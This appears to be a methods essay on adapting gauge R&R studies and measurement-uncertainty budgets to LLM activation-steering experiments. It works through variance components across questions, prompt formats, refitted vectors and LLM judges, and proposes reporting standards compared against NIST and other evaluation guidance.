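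SPC for Excel's *Acceptance Criteria for Measurement Systems Analysis (MSA)* (2018) gives an example in which three operators each measured five parts twice, giving 30 readings. The part averages ranged from 148 to 205, and the operator averages from 172.3 to 180.5. An analysis of variance separates these differences from the scatter between repeated readings. For each source of variation, it divides the sum of squared deviations by the degrees of freedom (the number of deviations that can vary independently) to get a mean square.

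| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | 4 | 3,137.8 | σ_r² + 2σ_po² + 6σ_p² |
| Operators | 2 | 192.4 | σ_r² + 2σ_po² + 10σ_o² |
| Parts × operators | 8 | 12.7 | σ_r² + 2σ_po² |
| Repeats | 15 | 41.8 | σ_r² |

Here σ_r² is the variance of repeated readings, σ_o² the variance between operators, σ_p² the variance between parts, and σ_po² the variance from the interaction, which is large when operators disagree more about some parts than others. Each multiplier is the number of readings in the corresponding average. For example, each part has six readings and each operator has ten.

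The estimated interaction variance is (12.7 − 41.8)/2, or −14.6. Sampling error can make an estimate negative, which a true variance can't be, when the true value is close to zero. The usual remedy is to assume no interaction and pool its mean square with that of the repeats, which gives 31.6 for σ_r². The variance between operators is then (192.4 − 31.6)/10, or 16.1, and the variance between parts is (3,137.8 − 31.6)/6, or 517.7. Parts make up 91.6 per cent of the total variance, repeats (repeatability) 5.6 per cent and operators (reproducibility) 2.8 per cent.

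### Questions, judges and vectors

In a steering experiment, the test questions correspond to the parts in a gauge study, the judges and prompt formats to the operators, and new answers to the same question to the repeated readings. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) adapts the gauge study to LLM judges to find individual verdicts that are likely to be wrong. It treats the items, the judges and changes to the judging conditions, such as swapping the order of two answers, as sources of variation. On the paper's five benchmarks, a panel's majority vote was wrong for 19 to 37 per cent of items.

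The comparison with a factory works well for that purpose because Ba and colleagues want to tell items apart, just as a manufacturer wants to tell thick parts from thin ones. It works less well for an average steering effect, which is less certain if steering strongly affects some questions and has no effect on others. This variation between questions is a source of error in a steering experiment, although the corresponding variation between parts is the signal, and the largest component, in the micrometer example.

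Repeats also differ because a part normally stays the same between measurements, while a language model writes a new answer each time. The variation between repeats therefore includes the model's randomness as well as the judge's. Scoring one saved answer several times is closer to measuring one part several times, but it measures only the judge's noise.

The standard gauge study also treats the operators as a random sample from a larger group. A reader of Wheeler's column objected that many factories have a few particular operators or machines and would learn more from estimating the bias of each. Teams usually choose their judges deliberately, so they too would learn more from estimating each judge's bias. Messing treats questions and prompt wordings as random samples but judges and temperatures as fixed choices.

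Refitting a steering vector on new training pairs is more like making a new batch of parts than remeasuring the old ones, so it has no counterpart in an ordinary gauge study.

### What remains after subtracting the baseline

Let y_s be the score of one answer, with s = 1 when the vector is on and s = 0 when it is off. A simple model of the score is

y_s = m + q_i + t_f + c_j + s·(δ + q′_i + t′_f + x′_if + w′_v + c′_j) + e_s

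where m is the overall baseline level. The terms q_i, t_f and c_j are the amounts by which question i, format f and judge j shift the score in both arms. δ is the average steering effect, and the terms with a prime are the amounts by which each choice changes that effect. Of these, x′_if belongs to a particular combination of question and format, and w′_v to a particular vector. The last term, e_s, is the noise from sampling one answer.

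If both arms use the same question, format and judge, the difference between them is

d = y_1 − y_0 = δ + q′_i + t′_f + x′_if + w′_v + c′_j + (e_1 − e_0)

Question difficulty and the judge's general leniency have cancelled, leaving only the variation that interacts with steering and the sampling noise from both arms.

Cancelling the shared part can determine whether a comparison detects a difference. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) compared all 1,653 pairs among 58 models. Pairing the scores by item showed significant differences in 54 of these comparisons after correction for the number of tests, while the same scores showed none without pairing.

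The interactions can still be large. In Zhu and colleagues' results, Gemini 3 Flash's average score had a standard deviation of 0.74 across the five judges. Subtracting GPT-5.2's score reduced the standard deviation to 0.28, but Gemini's average lead was only 0.03. Messing reports a similar problem on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. Across 17 models and six scaffolds, some models did better with one scaffold and others with another, and this interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The published intervals, which reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks, separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing included the interaction, the intervals overlapped for every pair.

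Averaging the differences over N questions, F formats, K answers, V vectors and J judges gives an effect with the variance

Var = σ_item²/N + σ_format²/F + σ_item×format²/(NF) + σ_sampling²/(NFK) + σ_refit²/V + σ_judge²/J

This extends the two-level sampling formula. Each σ is the standard deviation of one term in d, so σ_item measures how much the steering effect varies between questions, whatever their baseline scores. K is the number of answers to each question in each format and arm, and σ_sampling covers the noise from both arms.

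The formula leaves out some interactions. If a judge misreads particular answers, the error mostly ends up in the terms that shrink as the number of questions grows. But a vector may work best in the format the team used to build it. That would add a term divided by FV, which more questions can't reduce.

### The budget

In this hypothetical experiment, a judge scores each answer from −1 for confident to 1 for doubtful, and one point is 0.01 on that scale. The six standard deviations, in the order they appear in the formula, are 0.40, 0.05, 0.20, 0.60, 0.04 and 0.03. The team estimated all of them from a crossed pilot, so these are Type A evaluations.

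The next table compares two designs. Both use 100 questions, with one answer for each combination of question, format and arm. The narrow design has one format, one vector and one judge. The wide design has five formats, four vectors and three judges. Each entry gives a standard uncertainty in points, followed by its share of the total variance.

| Source | Standard deviation (points) | How the team estimated it | Narrow design | Wide design |
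|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 40 | Spread of effects between questions | 4.0 (15%) | 4.0 (44%) |
| Formats | 5 | Spread of effects between formats | 5.0 (24%) | 2.2 (14%) |
| Questions × formats | 20 | Spread left after allowing for both averages | 2.0 (4%) | 0.9 (2%) |
| Sampled answers | 60 | Repeated answers to the same prompt | 6.0 (34%) | 2.7 (20%) |
| Refitted vectors | 4 | Vectors built from separate training pairs | 4.0 (15%) | 2.0 (11%) |
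| Judges | 3 | Several judges scoring the same answers | 3.0 (8%) | 1.7 (8%) |
| Total | | | 10.3 (100%) | 6.0 (100%) |

In the narrow design, the six variances add up to 0.0106, and the square root is 0.103, or 10.3 points. Without the variances for formats, vectors and judges, the result is 7.5 points. With a coverage factor of 2, the team would report 16 ± 15 points from the incomplete budget and 16 ± 21 points from the full one.

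How much each source adds to the total uncertainty depends on its sample size as well as its standard deviation. The effect varies eight times as much between questions as between formats, but the format contributes more uncertainty because the team tested 100 questions and only one format. Adding more questions to the narrow design would never bring the total below 7.1 points, because formats, vectors and judges would still contribute 5.0, 4.0 and 3.0 points.

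In the wide design, the team balances the four vectors across prompts and formats. It might use the first vector for question 1 in format 1, the second for question 2 in format 1, and so on, shifting the assignment by one vector in each new format. Each vector then gets 25 questions in every format, and the team needs no more answers than with a single vector. The average effect may not stay at 16 points, but if it did, it would be 2.7 times its standard uncertainty.

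Some of this improvement comes from generating five times as many answers. The next table separates the effect of having more answers from the effect of how the team uses them.

| Design | Answers per arm | Standard uncertainty (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, one of everything else | 100 | 10.3 |
| 100 questions divided among five formats, four vectors and three judges | 100 | 8.2 |
| 100 questions with five answers each, one of everything else | 500 | 8.8 |
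| 500 questions, one of everything else | 500 | 7.8 |
| 100 questions, each in all five formats, four vectors and three judges | 500 | 6.0 |

Dividing the original 100 questions among formats, vectors and judges reduces the uncertainty more than sampling five times as many answers. It requires no extra answers, only three more vectors and access to two more judges. Such a thin design can't estimate the separate components well, so the team still needs a crossed pilot. The pilot needs at least two answers for each combination of question, format and arm, because otherwise σ_item×format and σ_sampling can't be separated.

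The right total also depends on the claim. For a claim about one published vector, the team would drop the refitting term, and the narrow design's uncertainty would be 9.5 points. If the claim were also limited to one exact format, the uncertainty would be 8.1 points.

A team that hasn't run a pilot can use a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. On many benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference between two models is close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of them. At a rate of 40 per cent, this predicts a scatter of 49 points between single questions, compared with 52 in the doubt experiment. The rule covers only the variation from questions and sampled answers, so the team still has to estimate the variation from formats, vectors and judges separately. Using another model's estimates for these is risky. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) reports that averaging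 five runs gave a reliability of at least 0.80 for 22 of 24 models but only about 0.07 for one of the others.

### Numerical settings

As in the doubt experiment, rounding and batch size need no separate line in the budget when they vary from answer to answer. This also applies to greedy decoding, where numerical noise may be all that remains of the sampling term. Teams should measure this noise rather than assume it is zero. *The Dice Roll Method* recalculated earlier results and found that runs at temperature zero varied for every combination of model and task.

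An inference engine or number format that stays the same throughout the experiment adds nothing to the budget if the claim is limited to that setting. If the claim covers other engines, the team should run both arms in each engine and see how much the effect changes. With only two or three engines, listing the effect for each is more informative than estimating a standard deviation.

### Known bias

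A team that corrects a known bias should include the uncertainty of the correction in the budget. Suppose people rate a sample of answers from both arms and find that the three judges together overstate the effect by 3 points, with a standard uncertainty of 2 points. The correction lowers the effect from 16 to 13 points. It applies to these particular judges, so its uncertainty replaces the judge term of 1.7 points. The total uncertainty rises only from 6.0 to 6.1 points, but the effect falls from 2.7 to 2.1 times its uncertainty.

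The sample has to include both steered and unsteered answers, because only a difference in how the judges score the two matters. This check is needed even when the judges' scores are consistent. In essay scoring, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that the judges gave consistent scores that were wrong in a direction specific to each judge.

Adding judges makes a score more repeatable but doesn't necessarily bring it much closer to human opinion. Using a set of summaries that experts had rated, Anand increased the number of items from ten to 50 and the number of judges from one to nine. Reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

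A bias can also change during the experiment. NIST's *Gauge R & R studies* lists drift among the problems a gauge study should look for. If a team uses a judge model through an online service, its scores may drift when the provider updates the model. Scoring both arms in the same session, in random order, keeps such a change from being mistaken for a steering effect.

### Few formats, vectors or judges

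A standard deviation estimated from a few judges or formats is very uncertain. If the effects are normally distributed and other noise is negligible, an estimate of 5 points from five formats has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 14 points, and an estimate of 3 points from three judges has an interval of about 1.6 to 19 points. At the upper end, the total for the wide design would be 12 points instead of 6. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) also warns that three phrasings of a scoring instruction are too few to estimate the variation between phrasings precisely.

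JCGM's guide offers a partial remedy, the Welch–Satterthwaite formula, which calculates the effective degrees of freedom of the total:

ν_eff = u_c⁴ / Σ_i (u_i⁴/ν_i)

Here u_i is the uncertainty from source i and ν_i is its degrees of freedom, which is one less than the number of formats, vectors or judges. For the wide design, ν_eff is about 69, so a coverage factor of 2 is adequate. If nearly all the uncertainty came from three judges, ν_eff would be about 2 and the factor would need to be 4.3. The formula uses the estimated components, so it does little to show when one of them is much too small by chance.

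Negative estimates are also more common with few levels, as with the interaction in the micrometer example. Anand leaves them negative when calculating the error variance, because rounding them up to zero would exaggerate the noise. A team calculating the uncertainty of its own result has more reason to worry about understating the noise, so setting them to zero is more cautious.

The team can also limit its claim to the judges it used. In Zhu and colleagues' formula, the judge variance is

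(σ_judge²/J) · (J_tot − J)/(J_tot − 1)

where J_tot is the size of the whole panel. The result is zero when every judge on the panel takes part. By this reasoning, the wide design has an uncertainty of 5.7 points for the effect according to its three judges, and 6.0 for the effect according to similar judges in general.

### Errors that are not independent

The formula divides σ_refit² by V on the assumption that each vector is trained on a separate set of pairs. Bootstrap resamples of the same 200 pairs can be used to estimate σ_refit, but they don't meet this assumption because they all share whatever is unusual about those pairs. Averaging the effects of four vectors trained on such resamples would therefore leave the full 4 points of uncertainty from the choice of pairs, and the total for the wide design would be at least 6.9 points.

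Reusing a baseline run causes a similar problem. Suppose a team tests four vectors on the same 100 questions against a single set of baseline answers, and the steered and baseline answers each contribute half the sampling variance of a comparison. Treating the four comparisons as independent gives a sampling uncertainty of 3.0 points for the average effect. The correct figure is 4.7, because the baseline noise is the same in all four comparisons and doesn't average out. The team can generate a new baseline for each vector or include the covariance in the calculation.

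Judges can share errors too. Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed about 2.2 times as much as judges from the same family. Running one model through two providers produced at most 5 per cent as much disagreement as using different models, so a second provider hardly counts as a second judge. Ba and colleagues warn that judges with similar training may agree for the same wrong reason, so the spread between them may not reveal the error.

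Comparing two baseline runs as if one were steered is a useful check on the sampling term. Anand did something similar with pairs of runs from the same system, whose true difference was zero, and found a false-positive rate of 2.5 per cent. But passing this check doesn't validate the whole budget, because without steering every interaction with steering is zero, so the comparison can't measure how much uncertainty the formats, vectors and judges add.

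### The 10 and 30 per cent limits

Factories often judge a gauge by dividing the standard deviation of the measuring process (repeats and operators combined) by the total standard deviation. Under AIAG's guidelines, a ratio below 10 per cent is generally adequate, 10 to 30 per cent may be acceptable for some uses, and above 30 per cent is unacceptable. AIAG warns in its manual against using these limits as the only test.

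The percentages aren't shares of a whole, because standard deviations don't add. Ermer's *Improved Gage R&R Measurement Studies* gives an example where the figures for equipment, operators and parts add up to 130.62 per cent. An analysis of variance on the same data gives shares of 3.45, 2.18 and 94.37 per cent, which add up to 100.

The micrometer example shows how easily the verdict can change. An older range-based method gives a ratio of 32 per cent, which is unacceptable, while the analysis of variance gives 29 per cent, which may be acceptable. Both ratios come from only five parts. Wheeler calls the estimate of variation between parts in such studies "soft", and here its uncertainty alone would allow a ratio from about 10 to 46 per cent.

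SPC for Excel found no rationale for the 10 and 30 per cent limits, and instead recommends Wheeler's classification, which uses the share of the total variance that comes from the parts. A gauge is First Class if this share is at least 80 per cent, because measurement then weakens a signal on a control chart by only about a tenth. The micrometer is First Class by this standard. One reader of Wheeler's column replied that the approach doesn't show whether a gauge is good enough for a product that must meet a specification. In *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle*, Jiang and Yang (2026) describe ratios that do use the specification, but warn that a limit for one ratio can't be applied to another without further assumptions about the process and the cost of mistakes.

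Applying any of these limits to steering research would wrongly make a measurement look better when the vector's effect was less consistent across questions. Suppose a team treated the questions as parts and everything else in the invented experiment as the gauge. For a single difference, the ratio would be 85 per cent, far above the limit. If the steering effect varied twice as much between questions, the ratio would improve to 62 per cent, but the uncertainty of the average effect in the narrow design would rise from 10.3 to 12.4 points.

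A steering team can instead start from the smallest effect that would matter in practice. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point effect, the team needs a standard uncertainty of about 3.6 points. With five formats, four vectors and three judges, the team would need about 3,200 questions, because those three sources alone contribute 3.5 points of uncertainty. With ten formats, eight vectors and six judges, about 300 questions would be enough.

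## What a paper should report, and the objections

Some discrepancies between published results would have been easier to explain if the original teams had recorded a little more. Noël couldn't tell which of two prompt layouts had produced the published scores, and Arad and colleagues had to sample their own instructions because AxBench hadn't released its set. The reporting standard proposed here has two levels. The minimum applies to every steering paper and consists mostly of facts the team already has. The full level applies to papers whose claims about a method or concept go beyond one vector in one setup.

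### The minimum level

The table shows a completed minimum-level entry for the doubt experiment. The added details, like the experiment, are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Measurand | The change in the share of answers that judge J marks as doubtful when vector v is added at layer 14 with α = 2, for questions like those tested, in template T at temperature 0.7 |
| Exact prompts | A public file with all 100 prompts as the model received them, including template markers and line endings, and the judge's instructions |
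| Decoding settings | Temperature 0.7, no top-p or top-k limit, at most 300 tokens, seed 1, one answer per question |
| Number format | bfloat16 for weights and activations |
| Batch size | 20 in both arms (five equal batches) |
| Hardware and software | One A100 GPU, PyTorch 2.4.1, Transformers 5.5.4 |
| Unsteered score | 40 of 100 doubtful (95 per cent Wilson interval 31 to 50 per cent), with the hook installed and α = 0 |
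| Paired results | 24 answers became doubtful, 6 became confident, 34 were doubtful in both arms and 36 in neither; a public file lists every item |
| Settings searched | 12 (four layers, three strengths), on 50 other questions |
| Control | 20 random directions matched by KL divergence; the largest effect was 9 points, so p = 1/21, or 0.048 |

The paired results are probably the most useful item for readers. The totals of 58 and 40 alone are consistent with anywhere from 18 to 98 changed answers, and so with a standard uncertainty of 3.8 to 9.7 points in the effect. With the full list of paired results, readers can calculate the uncertainty themselves, allow for groups of related questions, or leave out questions they consider faulty.

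The minimum level covers only what a team reports and leaves the experiment's design to them. A team that ran no control would write "none". A probing paper would also report how often two runs gave the same verdict on the same example. A circuit paper would also report the average overlap between bootstrap refits, for which Méloux and colleagues suggest a minimum of 0.8.

### The full level

At the full level, the team also publishes its uncertainty budget, refits the vector on separate training data, tests several formats and judges, and asks another team to reproduce the unsteered score. Each line of the budget should give the number of formats, vectors or judges used in the estimate. A final line should list known sources of variation that the team didn't estimate.

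For the wide design in the worked budget, the summary could read: "The effect was 16 points, with a standard uncertainty of 6.0 and an expanded uncertainty of 12 (k = 2). We used 100 questions, five formats, four vectors trained on separate pairs, and three judges. We did not estimate the uncertainty from the inference engine or the number format."

Suppose the team's unsteered score in that experiment is −20 points, and an outside team gets −17 with the same questions, formats and judges. The expanded uncertainty of each score then includes only the noise from sampled answers, and is 3.8 points. E_n is 3/√(3.8² + 3.8²), or about 0.6, so the two baselines agree.

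The outside team should write its own code, because teams that share a program can also share its bugs, as the DeepSpeed case showed. It needs only 500 answers and doesn't need the vector. But this check can't find an error that affects only the steered arm, such as DoLa's missing softmax.

### Comparison with existing guidance

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) invited comments on draft guidelines, AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026. The guidelines still seem to be a draft, since no final version had appeared by early December.

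Several of the draft's practices match the minimum level, judging by Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which reviews them one by one. Practice 1.1 covers the test's objective, which corresponds to the measurand. Practice 2.1 covers the settings, 3.1 the statistical analysis, 3.2 the release of item-level results and transcripts, and 3.3 how to qualify claims. The statistical guidance draws on an earlier NIST note about measurement uncertainty, and NIST's AI 800-3 supplies more advanced statistical models.

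The draft identifies two sources of variation, the sampled answers and the choice of test items. It warns that the analysis "may not statistically account for factors such as prompt format". A full-level paper would estimate the variation due to prompt format and list it separately in the budget.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to require repeated runs. The draft treats repeats mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers point out that one model may fail on the same tasks every time, while another with equal accuracy fails on different tasks in each run. This is a good argument for repeated runs in studies of agents or individual questions. For an average steering effect, adding new questions usually reduces the uncertainty more than repeated runs do.

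The second document is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators that builds on AI 800-2. The Network's members are institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It completed the guide in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

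The third is a checklist for behavioural and social science, which Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues introduced in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026). Two rounds of expert review reduced 29 candidate items to 14. The online version, *GUIDE-LLM*, adds optional items, including some that did not reach the required two-thirds majority.

| Minimum-level item | International Network | *GUIDE-LLM* |
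|---|---|---|
| Measurand | Precise definition of what the test measures | Only the purpose for which researchers used the model |
| Exact prompts | Prompt templates and full logs | Exact prompts and system instructions |
| Decoding settings | Yes | Yes |
| Number format | Any known details of how the provider runs the model | Yes, if it differs from the default |
| Batch size | Mentioned as a cause of variation, but not requested | No |
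| Hardware and software | Model version, provider and code version | Model version and code; GPU type optional |
| Unsteered score with interval | Uncertainty for results, but no unsteered run | No |
| Paired results | Full logs, but no pairing | No; transcripts optional |
| Settings searched | All settings tried and discarded | Changes to prompts only |
| Control | No | Comparison with other methods optional |

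The gaps are largest for the items specific to steering, because neither document is about changing a model's activations. The Network's guide mainly covers capability tests and excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, which is what most steering experiments measure. A team using GUIDE-LLM could describe its steering vector under "other adaptations", but no required item covers controls.

Both documents also include a check of automatic scores against human judgement, which the minimum level lacks. Any steering paper that relies on an LLM judge should add this check, with answers from both arms.

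The Network tells evaluators to choose settings on separate data, and suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final test. This split suits small steering experiments less well than the Network's other advice. With 100 questions, it would leave about 25 for the final test, and the uncertainty from questions and sampled answers in the doubt experiment would rise from 5.2 to 10.3 points. The Network notes that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of items matters more. A team with few questions should keep most of them for the final test.

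### Cost and speed

Reporting the minimum level takes little work, but running a good control can take a lot of compute. Testing 20 random directions on 100 questions requires 2,000 answers, ten times as many as the main comparison in the doubt experiment.

The pilot for an uncertainty budget can be smaller. Messing's smallest design has 30 items, two prompt wordings and three repeats, which makes 180 calls and costs less than a dollar. It shows which source of variation is largest but gives only a rough idea of its size. Messing recommends at least three wordings and five repeats for usable estimates, and at least two judges on part of the data for intervals with close to their stated coverage.

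A steering team has to run both arms, which doubles the smallest pilot to 360 answers. Adding a second vector to measure the effect of refitting raises the total to 540, compared with 1,000 for the full wide design.

The pilot can improve the main experiment enough to justify running it. On the MMLU questions, Messing used the estimated variances to choose how many items, wordings and repeats to include, which halved the typical error compared with testing in one wording at the same cost. On the safety test, designs with more than about 1,000 calls were hardly more precise than smaller ones.

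Cost is a sound objection for very large models and for agents that take many steps per task. The Network leaves open which practices evaluators with limited resources should prioritize. A steering team with few resources can report at the minimum level and limit its claim to the vector, format and judge it tested.

Researchers doing exploratory work also have a good argument against the full level. A team that tries 50 vectors in a week has no reason to prepare budgets for the 49 it abandons. But its software can save most of the minimum-level details automatically with every run. The guide *How to use GUIDE-LLM* recommends completing the checklist during a study rather than at the end. Doing so matters most for the number of settings searched, which is hard to reconstruct later.

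Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge that checklists can become a burden or encourage box-ticking, so they kept theirs short. But they note that researchers often leave out even the exact model version and prompts. In an exploratory paper, the team should present its best vector as a candidate for testing on new questions.

### False precision and convenient formats

A total such as 6.0 points can look more exact than it is. With only two formats, as in Messing's smallest pilot, the worked budget's calculation gives a 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation between formats with an upper limit of about 32 times the estimate. In Messing's simulations, 95 per cent intervals from designs with very few levels, such as three wordings, contained the true value only 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

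The objection therefore holds for any study with only two or three formats, vectors or judges. Researchers can use the budget from such a study to decide what to vary next, but shouldn't treat the total as precise. Messing restored the intended coverage with a parametric bootstrap, which repeatedly simulates data from the estimated variances and reruns the analysis. Leaving a poorly estimated source out of the budget would be worse, because that treats its contribution as zero.

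A budget also can't show that the test items cover the right content. Messing's example is a toxicity test with no coded hate speech. Its score could be very precise and still miss part of what people mean by toxicity.

A team could make its uncertainty look smaller by testing five nearly identical formats. This would have a limited effect in the worked budget. If the standard deviation between formats fell from 5 points to 1 and nothing else changed, the total would fall from 6.0 to 5.6 points in the wide design and from 10.3 to 9.1 in the narrow one.

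Choosing formats by their results would distort the findings more. Suppose the team tried ten formats, each with 100 questions and one answer per arm, and reported only the five with the largest effects. With the variances in the worked budget, this would inflate the average effect by about 6 points, as much as the standard uncertainty, and the budget would not account for this bias.

Developers have done something similar with benchmarks. Messing cites evidence that Meta tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and published only the best score.

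The risk is greatest in papers that compare a new method with a competitor, where the team has a reason to prefer one result. The team can reduce this risk by drawing formats at random from other researchers' published templates, fixing the list before the experiment, and reporting the effect in every format. The Network describes preregistration, or committing to a plan before collecting data, as best practice. A team could still hide an earlier search, so a reader who needs more assurance would have to repeat the experiment with new formats.

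### Measurands too vague for a budget

An uncertainty budget is of little use if nobody can say what the result measures. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, note that many AI evaluations don't state this precisely. They also list the use of hidden activations for measurement among the field's open questions. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) makes eight recommendations for benchmarks, the first of which is to define the phenomenon.

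Safety claims are especially prone to this problem. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

A team can often solve the problem by narrowing its claim. It can calculate an uncertainty for "the vector raises the share of answers that admit doubt, according to these three judges", but not for "the vector makes the model more honest". The narrower claim may interest fewer readers, and the team needs a separate argument to connect admitting doubt with honesty.

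When a claim has two reasonable meanings, such as refusing in multiple-choice answers and refusing in free text, the team should test both and give each effect its own uncertainty budget.

The objection applies fully to the claim that a vector is the model's own concept of doubt, because there may be no unique direction to find. The team can still give an uncertainty budget for the vector's effect on behaviour, but it should present its interpretation of the direction as a hypothesis.
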